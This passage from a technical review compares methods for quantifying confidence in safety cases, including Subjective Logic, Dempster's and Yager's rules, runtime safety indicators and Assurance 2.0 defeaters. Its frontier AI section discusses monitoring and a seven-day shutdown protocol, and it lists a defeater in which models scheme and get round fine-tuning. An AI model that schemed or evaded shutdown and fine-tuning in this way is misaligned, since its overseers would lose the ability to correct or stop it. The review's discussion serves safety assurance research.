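The example is an abstract argument about a system with two hazards, not a particular learned component. Two goals, G4 and G5, give redundant support for the control of the first hazard. Two alternative mitigations support the control of the second. Herd and colleagues set every inference to (0.95, 0, 0.05) if the premise holds and to complete disbelief if it fails, then try three sets of opinions about the evidence:

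| Evidence | Top goal |
|---|---|
| No information about any item | (0, 0, 1) |
| Full belief in all three items | (0.86, 0, 0.14) |
| (0.9, 0, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) |

All these inputs are illustrative, so the table shows how the calculation behaves, not how much confidence any system deserves. The choice of operator still affects the result. If the step that joins the two hazards simply multiplied the beliefs, the belief in the last row would be 0.66 instead of 0.74, and the argument would fall below a threshold of 0.7.

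The example also contains no conflict, because G5 has no evidence and stays at (0, 0, 1) throughout. If the field reports, (0, 0.6, 0.4), filled that gap in the last row, cumulative fusion with G4 and the same steps as before would change the top goal to about (0.60, 0.22, 0.18). Belief would fall and disbelief would rise, as they should. But uncertainty would also fall, from 0.21 to 0.18, even though the argument would now contain an unexplained contradiction.

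Assigning complete disbelief when a premise fails is meant to be conservative. It keeps belief low, but it also treats an invalid test as proof that the hazard is uncontrolled. An engineer can avoid this by assigning a separate opinion to the failure case, which requires one more judgement for each arrow.

Herd and colleagues call dependent evidence an open problem, since several metrics often come from the same data set or model. Averaging fusion handles this when the evidence concerns a single claim. Multiplication has no equivalent, so two goals that depend on the same images still count as independent.

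### When field data contradict the argument

All these calculations happen before the system goes into use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, provides for *safety performance indicators* (SPIs) to check the argument afterwards. An SPI is a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. A measurement that crosses the threshold is evidence that the claim is false.

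The method in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* turns such measurements into opinions. Its example is a construction zone assistant with a learned traffic cone detector. In design-time tests the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives the opinion (0.956, 0.043, 0.001). The researchers then added some uncertainty to allow for doubts about the data set.

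While the car drives in a simulator, a monitor examines ten frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Ten clean frames give the SPI an opinion of (0.83, 0, 0.17), and each violation moves 1/12 from belief to disbelief. The update has two steps:

1. Merge the SPI's opinion with the claim's opinion by cumulative fusion.
2. Move a share of the resulting belief to disbelief, in proportion to the SPI's disbelief, and leave the uncertainty unchanged.

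The operator in the second step, the *refuting challenger*, comes from Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*, who use Subjective Logic to calculate how defeaters affect an argument. It gives the method an answer that none of the merging operators gives. If the share moved equals the SPI's disbelief, the test result (0.9, 0, 0.1) and field data worth (0, 0.6, 0.4) lead to:

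| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | (0.78, 0.13, 0.09) |
| Yager's rule | (0.36, 0.06, 0.58) |
| Runtime update | (0.31, 0.60, 0.09) |

Yager's rule and the runtime update both cut the belief to about a third, but the runtime update assigns the rest to disbelief, as evidence that the claim is false. This seems the better description when a monitor has recorded the detector missing most of the cones in front of it.

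The researchers chose this behaviour deliberately and say that it departs from Bayesian updating. The departure can be large. If one frame in a window of ten is a violation, belief in the cone detector's original opinion, without the added uncertainty, drops from 0.956 to about 0.876. Nearly 200 more misses in the original test would have had the same effect. Restoring the belief would take about 4,400 clean frames, which is roughly two and a half minutes at 30 frames per second or seven and a half at 10.

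The number recovers too quickly to serve as confidence in a safety claim, because a few minutes of clean driving don't explain why the detector missed the cones, though it might recover too slowly for a warning light. The method also assumes that successive windows are independent, but ten frames of the same empty road are hardly independent of the next ten.

In the published simulations, violations lower belief in the claim and a stretch without any raises it, as intended. A short drive at night leaves some uncertainty because it provides little evidence. The monitor can calculate the SPI because the simulator provides the position of every cone. A car on a real road has no such data to show which cones it has missed, so engineers would need another sensor, a map or later human labelling to calculate the same SPI.

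Proposed responses to a falling number include more human supervision, collecting new data and retraining. To keep the system from switching back and forth, the proposal is to act only when a drop persists. Waiting gives up some of the speed that the immediate penalty was designed to provide.

### Choosing what to monitor

A safety case may contain hundreds of claims, and somebody has to decide which need a safety performance indicator (SPI). Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025) use belief functions to make that choice in *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*. Their example is also a construction zone assistant, and the top goal in its safety case is that the vehicle passes construction zones without colliding or leaving the road.

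Experts first rate the lowest goals by decision and confidence, and the conversion to masses is the one that the Toulouse group uses. The masses then pass up the argument through conjunctive steps:

| Goal | Decision, confidence | Belief, disbelief, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The first detection is early enough to avoid a collision | 0.5, 0.6 | (0.30, 0.30, 0.40) |
| The controller plans motion that avoids collisions | 0.75, 0.8 | (0.65, 0.15, 0.20) |
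| The controller minimises errors and finds the optimal solution | 1, 0.8 | (0.80, 0, 0.20) |
| The control variables are well defined | 0.5, 0.4 | (0.20, 0.20, 0.60) |
| The analysis covers varying road conditions | 0.75, 0.6 | (0.55, 0.05, 0.40) |
| Top goal | | (0.017, 0.548, 0.435) |

Laxman and colleagues say they use Dempster's rule, but their formulas have no conflict term. The formulas are the Toulouse ones for conjunctive and disjunctive steps, with every inference taken as certain, and Yager's rule would give the same result.

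The disbelief of 0.548 is alarming, but it comes from expert ratings, not from any accident or failed test. An expert who is undecided about a goal, with a confidence of 0.6, automatically contributes a disbelief of 0.3. The ratings are illustrative, so the top goal's triple doesn't measure the safety of a real vehicle.

Laxman and colleagues select the goals with an uncertainty above 0.2, which are the first, fourth and fifth in the table. Engineers then look for three kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater contradicts a claim, an *undermining* one casts doubt on the evidence, and an *undercutting* one gives conditions under which the conclusion could fail even though its premises are true. Engineers can answer some defeaters with further evidence. Where the answer depends on data from the road, they define an SPI.

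This produces four SPIs. One tracks how often the car first detects an object too late, measured by the time left before a collision. Two track how often the controller's output reaches its upper or lower limit. The fourth appears to track emergency braking in situations that the system had not identified. Each SPI has a named threshold with no value assigned, and there are no field data yet. If an SPI is violated, the plan is for engineers to analyse which parts of the safety case are affected and decide how to revise them, whereas the runtime update changes the number automatically. Engineers could combine the two by using the number to find where to look and the analysis to decide what to change.

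The selection step uses only uncertainty, so it would not select a goal rated (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), although the evidence indicates that the goal is false. Engineers would examine a goal with the same conflicting tests and field reports as before if the evidence were merged with Yager's rule, but not if it were merged with Dempster's. If the step also selected goals with disbelief above a limit, such as 0.1, it would select this goal under Dempster's rule too.

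## Two AI safety arguments that use neither rule

Dempster's and Yager's rules can both give a triple for a claim whose evidence conflicts. Under Assurance 2.0, engineers instead record the contrary evidence as a defeater, and they may not rely on the claim until they have dealt with the defeater. Two published arguments about AI systems follow this approach or a similar one. One is about a tool that detects cracks shown in photographs, and the other is about a frontier model's supposed inability to help with cyberattacks.

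### Conflict as unfinished work

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single measurement can capture confidence in a safety case. They separately assess how well the argument supports its claims, the doubts people have raised against it, and the risk from any doubts that remain. Their standard is *indefeasible* justification, which means the engineers are confident that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision to deploy the system.

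Each step of the argument should be deductive, meaning that the upper claim must be true if everything below it is true. A *side-claim* states what makes the step valid. For instance, if a step divides a claim by hazard, the side-claim is that the engineers have found all the hazards and considered them in combination. Bloomfield and Rushby insist on deductive steps because a step that merely "suggests" its conclusion leaves a doubt unidentified.

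A defeater can challenge any part of the argument and can have a supporting argument of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, give each claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. A defeater affects the claim it challenges as follows:

| State of the defeater | Value of the claim | What the engineers do next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Unsupported | Investigate it |
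| Sustained (shown to be true) | Unsupported | Change the argument, the system or both |
| Refuted | As if the defeater were absent | Keep the record for reviewers |
| Accepted as a residual doubt | As if the defeater were absent | Show that the risk is small enough |

A sustained defeater doesn't normally make the claim false. For example, "The tests left out night driving" could be true of a safe car. The exception is an *exact* defeater, which states the opposite of the claim.

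If a claim is unsupported, so is every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim. The bad operating history in the NASA reviewers' example would therefore block that argument.

Bloomfield and Rushby considered logics for drawing conclusions from contradictory information, as an emergency doctor must do while test results are still coming in. They found little use for these logics in safety cases, because they want engineers to resolve contradictions first. This seems reasonable before deployment, when engineers can usually postpone the decision, which an emergency doctor often can't do.

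Some doubts cannot be eliminated. For example, a system designed to survive two sensor faults could still suffer a third. Engineers can accept such a doubt as residual if its likelihood and worst consequences together pose little risk. Minor doubts also add up, so ten might be acceptable where a hundred would not be. The method therefore still requires judgements of degree, but engineers make them when deciding which doubts to accept, and the logical assessment then ignores those doubts.

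### A simple calculation for sound arguments

Evidence also has to carry enough weight before it can support a claim. One measure, which Bloomfield and Rushby attribute to Keynes, compares the probability of a claim C before and after seeing the evidence E:

log [P(C given E) / P(C)].

If an expert's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the measure is 0.26 in base-10 logarithms, which they call "rather lukewarm". By the same reasoning, evidence that everyone expected adds little. If engineers already expect a second round of tests to pass with 95% probability, a pass can multiply their confidence by at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

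Once an argument passes the logical checks, engineers can also calculate a probability for its top claim. Suppose a claim follows from a side-claim W and sub-claims S₁ to Sₙ. The two original formulas are:

- **Product:** P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ)
- **Sum of doubts:** 1 minus the total of the doubts, where the doubt about each item is 1 minus its probability. A negative result counts as 0.

The product assumes that the items are independent. The sum of doubts does not, and gives a lower bound. Both fall quickly as an argument grows. If every step has three sub-claims and a side-claim, and each item at the bottom has a probability of 0.99, the results are:

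| Levels of steps | Items at the bottom | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.08 | 0 |

Deleting a whole branch would raise the result, even though it would leave a gap in the argument. Partly for this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby used the numbers only to compare arguments or parts of an argument, even before they replaced both formulas. When a claim needs a probability, they prefer to include it in the claim, as in "the system fails less than once in a million uses", and then argue for that claim.

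They do need a single number to get from a safety case to a failure rate. If p is the probability that the system has no dangerous fault, and f is the chance that a faulty system fails on any one use, the probability of surviving n uses is

p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ.

This never drops below p, however large n becomes. Bloomfield and Rushby say that p must exceed 0.9 for the conclusions to be useful. Because the formulas above may not give a value that high, Bloomfield and Rushby expect people to judge the case as a whole instead. The assessment therefore still ends with a single number for confidence, based on expert judgement.

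Bloomfield and Rushby write mainly about conventional systems such as flight controls. They require "near-complete understanding" of how the system works, which nobody has for a large neural network.

### A crack detector that passed its test

*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) adapts Assurance 2.0 and tests it on a machine-learned tool that finds cracks in images. The top claim is that the tool detects cracks as well as experts who inspect the structure close up. The evidence is narrower, showing only that the tool's hit rate on a set of test images matches that of experts looking at the same images.

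The engineers need a justification for inferring the top claim from the test, namely that experts' performance on images represents their performance at the structure. The defeater is that experts might find more cracks in person. Suppose a structure has 100 cracks, and experts find 95 in person but only 85 in photographs. A tool that also finds 85 in photographs matches the experts in the test but misses ten more cracks than an ordinary inspection would.

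For each claim at the bottom of the argument, the engineers first decide whether their knowledge is strong. It has to meet four conditions:

- The evidence points consistently in one direction, there is enough of it, and somebody has looked for counter-evidence.
- Its interpretation is uncontroversial.
- The source is trustworthy and has no conflict of interest, or another trusted party has verified the evidence.
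- The methods are well established, or independent experts have checked them.

If the knowledge is strong, the engineers judge the claim true or false. Otherwise they judge it uncertain, unless they can control the matter and so treat the claim as an assumption. In the example, they assume that the photographs cover at least the areas an inspector would have examined, because somebody can check this.

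Under the first condition, two good reports that contradict each other leave the claim uncertain, because they don't point in one direction. This resembles an extreme form of Yager's rule in which any serious conflict assigns all the mass to ignorance.

Three-valued logic then carries the values upwards. An "and" is true if all its parts are true, false if any part is false, and otherwise uncertain. An "or" is true if any part is true. Hafver and colleagues add a rule for steps with a justification: if the justification is true, the claim takes the value of the argument below it, and if not, the claim is uncertain. With the rest of the example unchanged, this gives:

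| "Experts find more cracks in person" | "The tool matches close-up inspection" |
|---|---|
| False | True |
| Uncertain | Uncertain |
| True | Uncertain |

The example is in the middle row, so the tool has passed its test but the top claim is still uncertain. This result seems right, and averaging the evidence could easily have hidden the problem.

The result in the last row is less satisfactory. If experts do find 95 cracks in person and the tool finds 85, the tool is worse than an inspection and the top claim is false. The rule classes the claim only as uncertain, which is enough to stop anyone from accepting the tool but doesn't show the known shortfall.

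When the justification is true, a false argument can also make the claim above it false under this rule. Assurance 2.0 does not generally allow this inference. It is reasonable for the crack detector, because the test claim is meant to stand in for the top claim, but it would be a mistake where the argument is only one of several ways to establish the claim.

### The cost of having no degrees

Hafver and colleagues argue that nobody should accept an argument with any remaining uncertainty, so it doesn't matter which uncertainty is largest. But engineers with ten uncertain claims still have to decide which to investigate first. Hafver and colleagues mention a formula that could help:

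P(claim) = P(argument) × P(justification) + 0.5 × (1 − P(justification)).

The 0.5 in the formula stands for complete ignorance. If the argument has a probability of 0.95, raising the justification's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the claim's probability from about 0.73 to 0.91. They warn against using the formula because it would suggest more precision than the knowledge supports.

In Hafver and colleagues' method, as in the qualitative version of the Toulouse method, small doubts don't accumulate. A conjunction of twenty claims is true even if each claim only just counts as true. But if the claims were independent and each 95% likely, the probability that all twenty hold would be only 0.36. Hafver and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the method on real cases.

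### A model that supposedly cannot help attackers

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies Assurance 2.0 to an *inability argument*, an argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm. The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The argument's two branches cover known and new types of attack.

Developers can't test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the second branch relies on monitoring after deployment and on the seven-day shutdown claim mentioned earlier. The plan allows one day for detecting an attack, five for revising the safety case and one for shutting the model down. A side-claim is that these activities follow one another without delay.

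Many of these claims are forecasts, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable model. The researchers had no access to human experts, so they built a panel of 50 instances of GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model. They gave the instances roles such as economist or policy analyst and ran a version of the *Delphi method*, in which experts see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The panel stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of its answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure is an average weighted toward instances whose answers changed little between rounds.

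They first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities were better calibrated than the site's, meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened. This is encouraging but limited, because a forecaster who gives every event the same average probability can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

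The researchers then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters was to be sustained. The spread is the standard deviation over ten runs of the whole procedure:

| Defeater | Probability | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' own data sets undermine the evaluation | 73% | 4 |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 |
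| Developers have incentives not to shut down | 67% | 6 |
| Evaluators under pressure bias the tasks | 66% | 4 |
| Developers can't see how others enhance the model | 62% | 7 |
| Models scheme and get round fine-tuning | 19% | 5 |

The researchers treat the small spread as a sign of consistency. The spread shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that the answers are right. All 50 instances learned from the same data, so they could share the same mistake, much as two test reports can rely on the same bad labels. The first seven estimates are also too close together to give a clear ranking.

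Taken at face value, these figures would defeat the argument. There is a 27% chance that the most likely of the eight defeaters doesn't hold, so the chance that none of them holds can't be higher than that. If the defeaters were independent, it would be about 0.03%. The researchers expect further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of them.

### Why 99% was not enough

To show how probabilities move up the argument, the researchers used a separate set of numbers, which they assumed for illustration and did not take from the panel:

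| Claim | Given the evidence | Side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new attack within a day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The safety case is revised within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The model goes offline within a day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

Multiplying the last column by 0.8, the value for the claim that there are no delays, gives 0.17 for the seven-day limit. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, which is more than 1, so the sum-of-doubts formula gives 0. To reach 0.95 with either formula, all seven inputs would have to be about 0.993. This fragment is only a small part of the full argument.

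An estimate would have to be accurate to well under one percentage point to distinguish 0.993 from 0.98. Even setting aside whether they were correct, the panel's answers varied by four percentage points or more between runs.

The researchers give several reasons why quantification is hard. Data about the future use of a new technology may not exist, so experts have to guess. The claims also depend on one another, since the same budget and staff may serve monitoring, revision and shutdown. The researchers say both formulas assume independence, but only the product needs it. Assurance 2.0 also calls for assessing the risk of each residual doubt, and the risk of missing an unknown kind of attack is hard to assess.

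They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the numbers are useful mainly for comparisons. In the example, refuting the defeater about undetected attacks would raise the result from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting the one about the shutdown protocol would raise it only to 0.20. After factoring in their estimates of likelihood and effort, they give the first defeater a priority score of 1.38 and the second 0.85, so the team should start with the first. Practitioners may need more persuading. Of 19 interviewed in research the paper cites, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

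### One conflict under both approaches

Two findings about the shutdown protocol conflict in this example. A test of the protocol succeeded, but there is also evidence that decision-makers ignore it under pressure to keep the model online. The paper assumes 0.8 for the claim given the test, and 0.65 for the chance that the defeater is sustained. Translating these into (0.8, 0, 0.2) and (0, 0.65, 0.35) allows a comparison:

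| Treatment | "The model goes offline within a day" |
|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | (0.58, 0.27, 0.15) |
| Yager's rule | (0.28, 0.13, 0.59) |
| Discounting the test, with α = 0.35 | (0.28, 0, 0.72) |
| Defeater, open or sustained | Unsupported |
| Defeater, refuted | As if only the test existed |

The conflict accounts for 0.52 of the product mass. As before, Dempster's rule hides it and Yager's rule mixes it with missing evidence.

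Both rules also lose the reason for the disagreement. The second finding might show that the company will miss the deadline, or only that a calm test is weak evidence of what would happen in a real emergency. If it shows only that the test is weak evidence, it doesn't count against the claim, and discounting is the better model. A defeater is a written objection to a particular part of the argument. It can also point to a remedy, and the paper suggests giving an independent authority oversight of shutdown decisions.

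A defeater doesn't show how strong the evidence is. An open objection with a 5% chance of being right blocks the claim as completely as one with a 65% chance. Once someone marks the objection as refuted, it has no effect, even if the refutation is weak. A developer who wants to deploy therefore has a motive to mark objections as refuted too readily. The record remains, but a manager who sees only the final verdict won't know there was a dispute. Under either combination rule, the contrary finding would still lower belief in the claim. Someone must also reopen the defeater when new evidence appears after deployment, unless a runtime indicator adjusts confidence automatically, as in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*.

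### A search for frontier cases that use the rules

Two searches of the main preprint server for computer science found no frontier AI safety case that uses Dempster's or Yager's rule. One search paired frontier AI safety cases with Dempster–Shafer theory, and the other paired them with belief functions or Subjective Logic. The only paper on frontier safety cases they returned was *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, which mentions Dempster–Shafer theory as a more flexible alternative to its own formulas but does not apply it. The searches could have missed an example because they did not include Yager's name or cover developers' own websites.

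SRI International, where Rushby works, lists another application of Assurance 2.0 in this area, an inability case based on Google DeepMind's tests of language models for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind had organised its own detailed account of those tests as a safety case, without following a specific method.
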